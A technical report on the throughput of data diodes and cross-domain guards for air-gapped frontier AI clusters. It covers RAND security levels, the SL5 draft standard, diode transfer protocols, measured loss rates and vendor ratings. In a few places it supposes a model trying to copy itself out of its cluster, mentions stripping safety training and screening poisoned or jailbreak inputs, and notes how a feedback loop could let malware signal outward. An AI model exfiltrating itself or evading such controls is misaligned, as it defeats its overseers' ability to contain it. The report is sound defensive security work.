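# Throughput of data diodes and cross-domain guards compared with the needs of isolated AI clusters

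## What isolation asks of the connection into an AI cluster

An AI training cluster consists of thousands of specialised processors, with their storage and cabling, that work together for weeks or months to produce one large model. It normally connects to its owner's other networks and, through them, to the internet. An isolated cluster lacks this ordinary connection, and its owners reach it only through controlled transfers. Text, images, code and software still have to come in, and readings on temperature, faults and training progress have to go out so that people can tell whether the machines are running properly. Armed forces and industrial firms have long used special devices for such transfers. Whether those devices are fast enough for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their time, can largely be calculated from what has to cross, in which direction and after what kind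 of check.

### Why isolate a cluster

The file that needs protection contains the model's weights, the internal parameters whose values are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and doing so costs far less than training it, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen copy costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

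In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can also strip away the model's safety training. She added that algorithmic secrets are much harder to contain than weights because they can fit into a few lines of code, and that an enemy might sabotage a model or its training data. The model might also try to copy itself out, so she would treat it as a new type of insider.

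The reason to cut the network connection, instead of guarding it better, is that capable states break in using zero-days they have collected. These are software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about and so cannot repair. RAND cites Google's count of about 30 a year detected in use since 2014, which is a lower bound because some escape notice. Any program that accepts connections from the internet may contain one. RAND judged that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

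RAND therefore put isolation at the top of its scale of five security levels. Security Level 5 (SL5) describes a system that could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable states. At that level, weights outside production use sit in a "completely isolated network", and RAND expected the training environment to sit there too. It also said that SL5 was not achievable at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. Even at SL5, staff may on rare occasions take information out, up to a monthly limit and with several people's approval, and RAND allows for external connections that production requires. SL5 also inherits a level-4 measure that uses one-way devices to send monitoring logs to a separate network, where an intruder cannot edit them.

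Some owners have more ordinary concerns. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped language models on grounds of data sovereignty, security and privacy.

### The terms for a crossing

A *security domain* is a set of systems under one security policy and one level of trust. A company's office network is one domain, and an isolated cluster is another. An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between two domains, so data crosses only when somebody carries it, for instance on a disk. People also use the term loosely for networks whose only connections are controlled.

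A *data diode* is a device whose hardware lets data travel in one direction only. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre, a detector at the other, and no part that could send light back. Vendors sell diodes with proxy software as unidirectional gateways. A diode that points into a cluster cannot carry weights out, but it does not examine the data it carries, so it can let poisoned files in. A *guard* sits between two domains and inspects, filters or rebuilds content before passing it. A *cross-domain solution* is the complete assured system that moves data between domains, often a guard and diodes together.

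*Boundary traffic* is data that enters or leaves the isolated cluster, and *internal traffic* is data that moves among its processors and storage. Training creates an enormous amount of internal traffic because the processors constantly exchange intermediate results, but in a cluster on one site none of it has to pass through a diode. A diode is far slower than the cluster's internal network, but that doesn't show whether it is fast enough for the boundary traffic.

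### Two boundaries in the SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns RAND's top security level, SL5, into a set of controls. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from frontier laboratories, data-centre providers and government specialists, and that wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The controls are additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Version 0.1 is dated March 2026 and has been available as a paper since May. Because it is a preliminary draft and covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings and hardware, the absence of a rule is weak evidence that SL5 does not require one.

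The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, the authors' term for the network where a laboratory develops, trains and internally uses its protected models. They describe it as air-gapped and prohibit external network connections. It may still cover several sites, including remote offices, joined by encrypted links with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link. The authors say it is an open question whether such long-distance links can withstand a state attacker.

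This network contains the weight enclaves, which hold the systems with direct access to protected weights, including those for training, fine-tuning and inference (running a finished model to get answers). Only tested and signed code may run there. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network may directly connect one enclave to another. An outbound cap, enforced in hardware, limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who had beaten every other defence would still need an impractically long time to extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues cap only outbound flows, and they leave the size of the cap to be set according to the size of the model and the threat.

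The cap works because weights are big. The paper says explicitly that a laboratory needs some other control where the protected model is not much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A cap on volume does almost nothing to protect a secret a few lines long, so the outer boundary has to stop it from leaving.

This layout also determines which traffic crosses the boundary. The paper advises laboratories to put data-hungry systems inside the enclave, where they use none of the boundary's capacity. Training across several sites would add boundary traffic, because intermediate results that stay inside a single-site cluster would have to leave one enclave and enter another. Anything above the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The paper offers what it calls a speculative example, in which reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) runs at separate sites that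 synchronise once a day by moving media between them.

### How outside data gets in

A diode is itself a connection, so if the SL5 Network is not allowed any external network connections, it is unclear whether a laboratory may use a diode to bring in training data.

The information-flow controls described by Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to go first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated screening there checks for adversarial content, such as poisoned training data, inputs meant to break a model's restraints, and malicious patterns in code. Data that passes may move inward, and the rest goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The transfer mechanism must enforce the screening so that nothing can bypass it, but Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the mechanism. The general NIST text that they reprint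 mentions one-way hardware and high-assurance guards among the possibilities, but their own guidance on these controls prescribes neither.

The ban on external connections can be read in two ways. Under the strict reading, it covers a fibre from the staging area to the SL5 Network whichever way the data flows, so staff have to carry the data across on media. The looser reading is that the ban is aimed at ordinary two-way links, and that an inward diode or a guard is a legitimate way to transfer data. This fits the ban's stated purpose, which is to prevent unauthorised access and exfiltration. It also fits the draft's use of "air-gapped" for the weight enclaves, which have managed interfaces for deploying code and answering queries. The rules on buildings are harder to reconcile with the looser reading. Any system with network access to protected information must stand inside a hardened zone,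 and that rule might cover a staging area with even a one-way wire into the network. An inward diode therefore seems compatible with the draft's aims, but version 0.1 does not expressly allow one.

For throughput, the staging area may matter more than the choice of device. A laboratory can screen data there over days, on as many machines as it wants to buy, and send the approved data across afterwards. Screening then doesn't slow the link, as it can with a guard that inspects data in transit. The draft is inconsistent about how much data people must review, which could ruin any schedule. In its overview, external data stays in staging until it has been through both automated detection and human review. In the detailed control, people review only what the software has flagged or could not decide. Only the detailed version looks workable at the scale of a training set. Data that passes the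 screen may still be unsafe, because even the best available detection is, according to the draft, insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, does name diodes. Its design for SL5 facilities that protect models after training combines strict partitioning, one-way diodes and formally verified (mathematically proven correct) protocols for traffic between the partitions. According to the paper, builders can implement such centres today with proven technologies. This is a striking change from the 2024 verdict, but the paper recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so it claims only that such a centre is feasible, not that one has been built.

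The design is also meant only for inference. It assumes limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An inference centre doesn't need to take in a training corpus, only to receive questions and return answers, which are small when they are text. A diode that is easily fast enough for this could be far too slow for training, so the design is weak evidence about whether a diode could serve a training cluster.

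In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, slides from March with a RAND co-author, Comer and Young (2026) arrived at similar choices for a secure AI data centre: fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, and a service that tolerates delay and interruption. The more delay the service tolerates, the slower its link can be.

### Volume, rate and the claim to test

Engineers measure the volume of data in bytes and the rate at which it crosses a link in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, a terabyte is a trillion bytes, and a petabyte is a thousand terabytes. One gigabit per second (Gbps) is a billion bits per second. In 2024, RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes. Ten terabytes is 80 trillion bits, which take 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours, to cross a 10 Gbps link. A petabyte takes a hundred times as long, about nine days.

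Whether nine days is too slow depends on the deadline. The *required rate* is the volume of data that must cross divided by the time allowed. Moving the petabyte in a month requires about 3 Gbps.

Three device speeds are easy to confuse. *Rated bandwidth* is the maximum that the manufacturer states. *Usable throughput* is the rate at which complete, correct data reaches the far side after overhead and losses. *Inspected throughput* is the rate at which a guard can pass content that it has fully checked. The *gap ratio* is the required rate divided by the usable or inspected throughput of one device. If the ratio is above 1, a single device is too slow. Moving the petabyte in a month through a diode with a usable throughput of 10 Gbps gives a ratio of about 0.3.

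The argument that today's devices would hold back an isolated training cluster rests on four premises:

1. The devices available carry from one to tens of Gbps.
2. Frontier training needs petabytes of data in and fast telemetry (operating readings from the machines) out.
3. One device therefore falls far short.
4. Adding devices side by side does not make up the difference.

Any one of these premises could be false even if the others are true. Device speeds in Gbps and a data volume in petabytes do not establish a shortfall without a deadline for the transfer. The practical conclusion depends on the last premise, because a gap that a laboratory could close by buying ten diodes would only be an expense.

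In their proposals, the people who want isolated clusters do not ask for faster diodes or guards, as they might if the shortfall were plain. RAND asked in 2024 for devices with an interface built for machine learning, modelled on hardware security modules, which are sealed units that use secret keys without releasing them. Thiergart and colleagues want processors with stronger built-in security, research on detecting adversarial content, and ideas for training across sites using physical media.

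The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published a plan for a national effort towards SL5 by people behind RAND's 2024 report. To control access to weights, the plan calls for limits on throughput, vetted interfaces, and air-gapped networks for the most flexible kinds of work. It proposes hardware research on secure components, confidential computing (keeping data protected while a processor works on it) and resistance to physical attack. Its first prototype facilities would run inference but not pretraining, the long initial phase of training on bulk data. When IFP and the SL5 drafters discuss throughput, they want less of it because they worry that the weights could be carried out.

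## Rated and usable bandwidth of data diodes

A diode rated at 10 Gbps delivers less than 10 gigabits of file data per second, because packet headers and the extra data sent in case packets are lost take up part of the link. The computers at either end may also be too slow to keep up. The argument that diodes would hold back an isolated cluster is based on rated speeds of one to tens of Gbps, but some makers rate the light signal, others the stream of packets or the finished file transfer.

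### The path of a file through a diode

A laboratory that sends a screened file from its staging area into the cluster through a diode cannot use TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. Under TCP, the two computers exchange messages to open a connection, the receiver confirms each portion of the file as it arrives, and the sender repeats anything that goes unconfirmed. The diode blocks every message from the receiver, including these confirmations.

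Vendors get round this with two proxy servers, one on each side of the diode. *Fast, hardware-based network security*, a data sheet from the Danish maker Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, calls them the pitcher and the catcher. The staging computer opens a normal connection to the pitcher and sends the file. The pitcher returns every confirmation that TCP expects and stores the file on its disk, and the connection ends at the pitcher. The proxies' disk space is the only limit on file size, according to Arbit's *Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE CORE* (2024).

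The pitcher then cuts the file into numbered packets and sends them by UDP, a simpler protocol that does not wait for confirmations. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* page describes the same step for its Data Diode Solution. The packets cross the fibre as pulses of light. BAE's 2018 data sheet, *Data Diode*, describes its diode as a repeater whose electronics pass a signal only from input to output. Arbit instead puts the one-way part in a small module that plugs into the receiving server and only turns incoming light into an electrical signal.

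On the far side of the diode, the catcher puts the packets in order, rebuilds the file and opens a second ordinary connection to deliver it to a machine in the cluster. The staging computer can confirm only that the file reached the pitcher, so the transfer would look successful from outside the cluster even if half the file were then lost on the fibre.

Ordinary network equipment also depends on return signals in less obvious ways. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built a diode for about $70 from two fibre converters and an optical splitter, and covered the receiver's transmitting port with electrical tape. The sending converter would not work until it detected light on its own receiving port, so they used the splitter to send some of its signal back to it. They also had to enter the receiver's hardware address by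 hand, because a computer normally learns that address from a reply to its request. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, and much of what the buyer gets is hardware and software that already handle such problems.

### Sending without a reply

The receiver can detect from the numbering that a packet is missing, but it cannot request it again. It may also be unable to detect whether a transfer has finished. The documentation for a separately maintained version of Lidi, transfer software from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes two timers that address this. One forces the receiver to rebuild the current block of data from whatever has arrived, and the other closes the session. In Story and den Besten's tests, Lidi's receiving program never exited after a failed transfer. With another program, UDPcast, a receiver that had apparently missed the opening packet was still running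 hours later.

The American vendor OPSWAT advertises "Assured delivery with no data loss" in *MetaDefender Diode X*, but warns in its technical guide, *Cross-Domain Transfer (Data Diode)*, that a diode gives no delivery acknowledgement. The two statements are compatible only if "assured" refers to precautions that the sender takes in advance.

The simplest precaution is to send more slowly than the link allows, so that the receiver can keep up. Another is to send everything twice. BAE offers a version of this for users who cannot tolerate an outage, replicating all data over two diode links at once.

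Error-correcting data uses less bandwidth than a full second copy. The sender divides the file into blocks and calculates some repair packets from each block. The receiver can use any of these to replace any lost packets in the block, so the sender does not need to know which packets were lost. This works as long as the losses in a block do not exceed the repair packets. The version of lidi that Story and den Besten tested makes blocks of 734,928 bytes, or about 500 packets, and by default adds 2 per cent repair data, so it can replace up to about ten lost packets per block.

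A laboratory could also restore some feedback by adding a list of missing packets to the telemetry that an isolated cluster already sends out by another path. The list would add little data, but it would join two one-way links into a loop. Malicious software inside the cluster could then slowly exchange messages with whoever controls it from outside.

### Calculating usable throughput

Usable throughput is the rated bandwidth less the headers and the repair data. As a formula:

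U = R × e ÷ (1 + r)

Here R is the rated bandwidth, or the sender's transmission rate if that is set lower; e is the share of the link left after headers; and r is the amount of repair data as a fraction of the original data. If the sender transmits everything twice, r is 1.

The settings in the lidi guide *Performance and fiability parameters* give a worked example. A standard packet has 1,500 bytes, of which headers occupy 36, so 1,464 remain. Ethernet adds another 38 bytes of framing and spacing on the fibre, which makes e equal to 1,464 ÷ 1,538, or 0.952. The default repair data is 10 per cent, so r is 0.1. On a 10 Gbps link:

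U = 10 × 0.952 ÷ 1.1 = 8.65 Gbps

Headers take up about 0.48 Gbps and repair data about 0.87 Gbps. Together they lengthen the transfer of a petabyte from about nine days to nearly eleven. With 50 per cent repair data, usable throughput falls to 6.3 Gbps and the transfer takes between fourteen and fifteen days. Larger packets help a little, because at 9,000 bytes headers and framing take up less than 1 per cent of the link.

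The result is an upper limit because the formula assumes that the pitcher can read files from disk fast enough to fill the link, that the catcher can write them just as fast, and that the repair data is enough to cover the losses.

### Measured speed and loss

Story and den Besten tested these assumptions on a 1 Gbps diode between two small Linux computers. They used three existing programs, netcat, UDPcast and lidi, and two of their own, pydiode, which can send every chunk more than once, and a bare-bones program named minimal. For each setting of each program, they sent one gigabit of random data 10,000 times and compared checksums, short codes that reveal any change to the data. The last column of the table shows one gigabit divided by their average time.

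| Program and setting | Transfers that succeeded | Average time | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat, no protection | 93.89% | 1.07 s | 0.93 Gbps |
| lidi, 2% repair data (default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s | 0.90 Gbps |
| lidi, 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s | 0.62 Gbps |
| pydiode, everything sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s | 0.43 Gbps |
| minimal, paced at 0.5 Gbps | 100% | 2.45 s | 0.41 Gbps |
| UDPcast, 25% repair data, paced at 0.75 Gbps | 100% | 3.98 s | 0.25 Gbps |

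The time for netcat excludes the one second it waits before closing. The fastest setting with no failures was lidi with 50 per cent repair data, which delivered 62 per cent of the rated bandwidth.

The formula predicts lidi's times closely. With 50 per cent repair data, the predicted time is 1.58 seconds and the measured time is 1.61 seconds. With 2 per cent, they are 1.07 and 1.11 seconds. Headers and repair data therefore explain most of lidi's loss of speed. UDPcast is much slower than the formula's prediction of about 0.57 Gbps, so something other than headers and repair data must be slowing it down.

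For a large cluster, the cause of the failures matters more than the exact speeds. In the main Linux tests, 99.99 per cent of the lost packets had crossed the fibre safely. The operating system then discarded them because the receiving program read packets too slowly and the buffer, the memory where they wait, filled up. Roughly one packet in 50 million was lost for any other reason.

Packet losses also came in clusters. When lidi's default setting failed, the operating system had typically dropped 57 packets, far more than ten repair packets could replace if most of the losses fell in one block. With 50 per cent repair data, lidi's transfers succeeded every time despite similar losses.

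Sending data more slowly did not always make transfers more reliable. When `minimal` used a single thread, it stopped reading from the network whenever it wrote out data, and only 33 per cent of transfers succeeded at 0.5 Gbps, compared with 99 per cent at 1 Gbps. With a separate thread for writing, all transfers at 0.5 Gbps succeeded.

These results probably understate what a laboratory could achieve at 1 Gbps. Story and den Besten mostly avoided settings that need administrator rights, so that their results would also apply to phones. Linux gives an ordinary program a receive buffer of 213 kilobytes. When they used administrator rights to enlarge it to 8.4 megabytes, minimal completed all 10,000 transfers with its pace set to 1 Gbps and no repair data, averaging 1.40 seconds per transfer. A laboratory has full control over its own servers and would make this change.

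If a receiving program stops reading, a 213-kilobyte buffer fills in 1.7 milliseconds at 1 Gbps and in 17 microseconds at 100 Gbps. ANSSI's *Tweaking parameters* recommends a buffer of about 98 megabytes on lidi's receiving side, which would take 78 milliseconds to fill at 10 Gbps. It also recommends larger buffers on the sending side for speeds above 2.5 Gbps. According to the guide to the fork, one thread can encode and send up to 3 Gbps, and several threads can reach 10 Gbps or more. The guide does not describe a test behind these numbers, so they are better read as design targets.

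Even 10,000 successes in 10,000 trials are weak evidence that a petabyte would arrive intact, because each series moved 1.25 terabytes, 1/800 of that amount. By the usual statistical rule, no failures in 10,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which could damage as many as 2,400 of the eight million gigabits in a petabyte. One of minimal's settings passed all its trials in one experiment but failed once when Story and den Besten ran it again in another.

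This is a small problem for training data. The catcher can detect damaged files with a checksum and discard them, and a corpus that has lost 0.03 per cent of its text is still good. A software update with a missing piece is useless, but updates are small enough to send several times.

No independent test of a commercial diode at 10 Gbps or more appears to be public. Usable throughput figures for these diodes are therefore either the maker's own or estimates from the formula.

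### What the makers' ratings measure

Most established diodes are rated at no more than 10 Gbps. BAE's 2018 data sheet lists models at 100 megabits per second (Mbps), 1 Gbps and 10 Gbps. These are the speeds of the optical repeater, before any proxy software. The page on the newer XTS Diode in BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* lists 10 gigabits of throughput and mentions built-in error correction, but doesn't specify whether the figure excludes the correction data. Arbit sells 1 and 10 Gbps versions, named after the Ethernet standards they use. OPSWAT offers its Diode X at 100 Mbps, 1 Gbps or 10 Gbps. It also publishes tested delays of 10.6 milliseconds for TCP and 0.7 milliseconds for UDP, but these measure latency, not throughput.

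The Dutch company Fox-IT rates its package of diode, proxy servers and software at up to 10 Gbps in its *Fox DataDiode Data Sheet* (2022). Nexor sells 1 and 10 Gbps models. The fastest established product is the ELIPS-SD from the French company Thales, which rates it at up to 25 Gbps. The ELIPS-SD is a passive optical component that contains no electronics and needs no power.

Fastback, from the American firm Probity, is a kit of ordinary 10 Gbps network cards, fibre parts and software. Probity rates it at 8 Gbps per interface, about what the formula predicts for a 10 Gbps link with a modest amount of repair data. This is the only rating in the group below the speed of the underlying cards, which suggests Probity was counting delivered data. Elsewhere on the same sheet, however, Probity lists the combined capacity of six kits as 60 Gbps, not the 48 Gbps they would carry at 8 Gbps each.

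Three makers advertise data diodes that run at 100 Gbps. Owl Cyber Defense, an American company, describes its Talon Torrent line in *Next-Gen High Speed Data Diode Solutions* (2025) and one appliance from that line in *Owl Talon Torrent 1U Data Diode* (2025). Patton (2026), an American maker of network equipment, announced the QSFX-100DD, a one-way optical module that plugs into a standard network port. Garland Technology's *1U Hardware Data Diode* describes a single box with four separate one-way connections of 100 Gbps each.

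| Product | Rated bandwidth | What the rating measures | Evaluation or listing that the maker claims | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl Talon Torrent card kits | 10, 50 or 100 Gbps | Throughput of the cards; Owl also describes it as file transfer | US government validation, announced in 2026 | Owl Cyber Defense, May 2025 |
| Owl Talon Torrent 1U | 10 Gbps | Maximum throughput of the complete appliance | Pending at the time | Owl Cyber Defense, July 2025 |
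| BAE Data Diode | 100 Mbps, 1 or 10 Gbps | Optical link | Common Criteria EAL7+ and US baseline, neither for the 10 Gbps model | BAE Systems, 2018 |
| BAE XTS Diode | 10 Gbps | Throughput, not defined further | Compliance with US "Raise the Bar" rules | BAE Systems, undated |
| Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE | 1 or 10 Gbps | Ethernet link | Common Criteria EAL7+ | Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, May 2024 |
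| OPSWAT MetaDefender Diode X | 100 Mbps, 1 or 10 Gbps | Throughput of the complete unit, not defined further | Common Criteria EAL4+ | OPSWAT, undated |
| Fox DataDiode | Up to 10 Gbps | Speed of the complete package, not defined further | Common Criteria EAL7+ | Fox-IT, September 2022 |
| Probity Fastback | 8 Gbps per interface | Apparently delivered data, on 10 Gbps cards | Place on the US list of data diodes | Probity, 2023 |
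| Thales ELIPS-SD | Up to 25 Gbps | Throughput of the optical component | Approval for French, NATO and EU secrets | Thales, undated |
| Patton QSFX-100DD | Up to 100 Gbps | Optical link | None | Patton, January 2026 |
| Garland 1U 100G | 100 Gbps on each of four connections | Ethernet packets | None | Garland Technology, undated |

### The 100 Gbps products

Data diodes are no longer limited to rated bandwidths of tens of Gbps. It is less certain whether anyone can move files through one at 100 Gbps.

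Owl says its Talon Torrent diodes can transfer files at up to 100 Gbps, but its data sheet for the 1U appliance gives a maximum of 10 Gbps. The figures differ because Talon Torrent is a family of products. Owl's May 2025 brochure lists three card kits, rated at 10, 50 and 100 Gbps. Owl pairs the 100 Gbps kit with two separate Dell servers, and the other two kits with a compact chassis that holds both servers in one unit. The 1U appliance uses the compact chassis, so the 100 Gbps figure does not apply to it.

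The 100 Gbps figure may also overstate file-transfer speed. In the hardware list, Owl gives it as the throughput of the diode card. If the cards' optical link runs at 100 Gbps, files must cross more slowly, because headers and any repair data also use the link. With 9,000-byte packets and 10 per cent repair data, about 90 Gbps would be left for files.

Owl's technology chief, Tim Fahl, said at the product's launch that actual performance depends on the deployment, including how efficiently data reaches the diode (IC News, *Owl Cyber Defense unveils Owl Talon Torrent*). To fill a 100 Gbps link, the sending side must read 12.5 gigabytes from storage every second and the receiving side must write as much. A laboratory that runs a training cluster can buy storage that fast, but the speed then depends on the laboratory's engineering as well as Owl's. Owl's brochure, data sheet and announcements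 do not give a file size, duration or loss rate for any transfer. Owl's claim is plausible, but nobody outside the company seems to have publicly checked it.

Patton and Garland sell the optical part alone. Patton's module carries four channels of 25 Gbps over up to 10 kilometres. It was open for pre-order in January 2026, with delivery expected in April. Garland's box has no network address, needs no configuration, and passes any Ethernet packet from an input port to the matching output. The company sells it for network monitoring, where a copy of the traffic goes to a security sensor that must not be able to send anything back. Unlike a file transfer, a sensor can usually tolerate an occasional lost packet.

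To move files through either product, a laboratory would have to supply its own proxies. It could reasonably start with commodity servers and open-source software such as lidi. At 3 Gbps per thread, lidi would need about 34 sending threads to reach 100 Gbps, if it scales that far; the published tests stop at 1 Gbps. The receiver would have to handle about eight million standard packets a second, or 1.4 million 9,000-byte packets. Frontier laboratories employ people who could build such proxies, but neither Patton nor Garland lists them in its catalogue.

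### Certificates and listings

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. Its evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how rigorously evaluators examined a product's security claims and do not measure its speed. A plus sign after the level means that the evaluators checked some additional requirements.

Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025), which defines what the evaluators examined for the renewed certificate, limits the evaluation to the plug-in module and to a single property, that nothing can travel backwards through it. The optional proxy software is outside the scope. Arbit notes that the security policy does not guarantee that information entering the module will come out on the other side. A diode that lost half its packets could therefore keep its EAL7+ certificate. NATO's catalogue entry,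 *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE*, adds that every installation needs its own accreditation.

Other certificates cover different parts of a product. OPSWAT (2024) submitted the sending and receiving software of a related product, the NetWall Optical Diode, for evaluation. A security target for the Fox DataDiode (Gedrojc, 2010) covers the one-way hardware.

A certificate may also leave out the fastest model in a range. In 2018, BAE's EAL7+ certification and its listing on the US baseline of approved products covered the 100 Mbps and 1 Gbps diodes but not the 10 Gbps one, so the "EAL7+" and "10 Gbps" on its data sheet did not describe the same product. Arbit's certificate, by contrast, specifically covers the 10 Gbps module.

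In the United States, the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office (NCDSMO) sets the Raise the Bar requirements for equipment that connects government networks of different classification. The National Security Agency (NSA) assesses diodes against them, and the office's website lists those that pass. Probity says Fastback is on the list. In a joint announcement with Probity in May, Patton (2026) also described its own 10 Gbps modules as NSA-listed. Patton mentioned the 100 Gbps module in the announcement but did not describe it as NSA-listed.

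Patton and Garland do not claim a Common Criteria certificate or an NCDSMO listing for their 100 Gbps products. Patton says only that its module supports guidance from the Department of Homeland Security, which is not an evaluation. Owl Cyber Defense does not claim a Common Criteria certificate for Talon Torrent either, but it announced in February 2026 that the product had passed a U.S. government evaluation as a protocol filtering diode (*U.S. Government Verifies Owl Talon Torrent as Approved Protocol Filtering Diode*). Such a diode takes incoming data out of its network protocol, checks it against the protocol's rules and rebuilds it, all in hardware instead of proxy software. This checks only the data's form and is much shallower than a guard's inspection of its content.

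The announcement supersedes the "pending" status in the 2025 data sheet, but it credits the US government without naming the NCDSMO, so it does not by itself establish that Talon Torrent is on that office's list. It also describes the product as available at several speeds up to 100 Gbps without specifying which card kits the evaluators examined. This matters because in BAE's range, a certificate applied to some models and not others. Talon Torrent is the only candidate for a laboratory that wants both 100 Gbps and a government evaluation, and the laboratory would need Owl to confirm in writing that the evaluation covers the 100 Gbps cards.

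## Throughput of guards that inspect what they pass

Unlike a diode, a guard opens each item and blocks it unless it fits rules that the owner wrote in advance. It therefore does more work per gigabit than a diode, and how much more depends on what the data contains. Makers publish guard speeds of about 1 to 100 Gbps, much like the range for diodes, but few state what the guard was checking at that speed. Where a maker gives separate figures for continuous streams and files, the file figure is lower, in one case by a factor of at least 19.

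### From arrival to release

When a server in the staging area sends a file into the cluster through a guard, the guard first confirms who the sender is and ends the network connection on its own outer side, as a diode's proxy does, so none of the original packets travel further. It then identifies the file's type and rejects any type that is not on its list of allowed types. Under the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), the guard should also open archives and documents that contain other files, and process each item inside separately.

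Checking the content usually takes the most effort. For a simple format, the guard compares the file with a schema, a formal description of a valid file. For a complex format such as PDF, the guard can take the file apart, drop everything that does not fit the format's specification and build a clean copy from the rest. In the design in BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Hardware Portfolio*, software rewrites the complex file in a simple form, programmable chips check that form, and more software rebuilds the file on the far side. BAE uses this design because it considers a robust checker for complex formats infeasible.

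The guard then applies the release rules, which may cover the file's classification label, digital signature or destination and sometimes require a person's approval. Finally, it logs the decision and opens a new connection to deliver the file.

| Stage | What the guard does | What its time depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Authenticates the sender, ends the connection, takes in the data | Bytes, plus a fixed cost per file |
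| Identify the format | Reads the file's opening bytes, unpacks archives | Mostly the number of files |
| Check or rebuild | Scans for malware, compares with a schema or rewrites the file | Bytes and the complexity of the format, plus a fixed cost per file |
| Apply release rules | Checks label, signature and destination | Mostly the number of files; a person's time where the rules require approval |
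| Log | Records the decision | The number of files |
| Forward | Opens a new connection and sends the data | Bytes, plus a fixed cost per file |

Makers do not publish timings for the separate stages, so the last column is inferred from what each stage has to do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises owners to reset the software that handles complex formats between sessions, because a malicious file might have taken it over. If every file counts as a session, this reset is one of the fixed delays added to each file.

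### Published speeds

*High Speed Guard* (2025), a data sheet from Everfox, an American company that formerly traded as Forcepoint, claims speeds of more than 9 Gbps on a 10 Gbps network. The guard reaches this speed with a protocol that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency helped define for fast bulk delivery and that Everfox recommends for large payloads. With its ordinary file drop box, which collects files from a server and copies them across, the guard moves 1.8 to 3 terabytes an hour, or 4 to 6.7 Gbps. Everfox does not give the file sizes or filters behind either figure. Its product page, *Share Sensitive Intelligence Rapidly*, lists the top speed as "9 GB/s", which would be 72 Gbps, but the data sheet spells out gigabits and a 10 Gbps network could not carry that much.

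The difference is much larger for the Data Guard, which Forcepoint described in a 2019 data sheet and Everfox now sells. It carries up to 8.5 Gbps over TCP, 6 Gbps over HTTPS (the web's encrypted protocol) and 5 Gbps over UDP. For files, Forcepoint gives "up to 200Gb/hr", which is 0.06 Gbps if "Gb" means gigabits and 0.44 Gbps if it means gigabytes. NATO's *Everfox Data Guard*, a catalogue entry last updated in August 2026, still lists the same numbers.

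Boeing's *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection* gives a tested speed of up to 6 Gbps for the standard system and 800 Mbps for the vehicle and aircraft version. Boeing says HardwareWall ranked fastest in independent tests "with specific data types and data validation requirements", but doesn't specify the types or requirements. Owl Cyber Defense rates its XD Bridge ST, a guard for fixed-format and structured data, at up to 10 Gbps and its XD Guardian XML at up to 1 Gbps. Owl labels both figures as bandwidth, so they may only be the speed of the network ports. NATO's catalogue also includes the *TSF 401*, a filter for structured data with a combined throughput of up to 20 Gbps.

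BAE Systems' Secure Transfer Gateway has the highest rated transfer speed, at up to 25 Gbps per processing blade and 100 Gbps for a chassis of four. BAE says the speed varies with the data type and the security control. The hardware checks the syntax of structured data in pieces of up to 2 gigabytes. It can also wrap data it cannot verify in a protective envelope and deliver it unchecked, with no size limit. BAE doesn't say which of these modes reaches 25 Gbps. Its brochure also lists 40 Gbps of network connectivity for a full chassis in one place and for each blade in another, and only the per-blade figure would allow 100 Gbps.

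*BAE Newest Cross Domain Solution Passes UK CAPS Evaluation* (2024), a press release in ASDNews, gives an even larger figure for the same hardware, "wire-speed throughput of 160Gbps". BAE's brochure calls this "raw application power" and lists the chassis's capacity as 100 high-definition video streams. Those streams would total 1 Gbps if compressed to an assumed 10 Mbps each, or about 149 Gbps uncompressed. The 160 Gbps may therefore count decoded video inside the machine, in which case it has little to do with how fast files cross the guard.

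| Guard | Published speed | What passes at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Everfox High Speed Guard | Over 9 Gbps | Bulk data over a specialised protocol |
| Same, file drop box | 4 to 6.7 Gbps | Files of unstated size |
| Forcepoint Data Guard | 5 to 8.5 Gbps | Network streams, depending on protocol |
| Same, file drop box | 0.06 or 0.44 Gbps | Files of unstated size |
| Boeing HardwareWall | Up to 6 Gbps | Not stated |
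| Owl Cyber Defense XD Bridge ST | Up to 10 Gbps | Fixed-format and structured data; stated as bandwidth |
| Owl Cyber Defense XD Guardian XML | Up to 1 Gbps | Fixed-format and structured data; stated as bandwidth |
| *TSF 401* | Up to 20 Gbps | Structured data |
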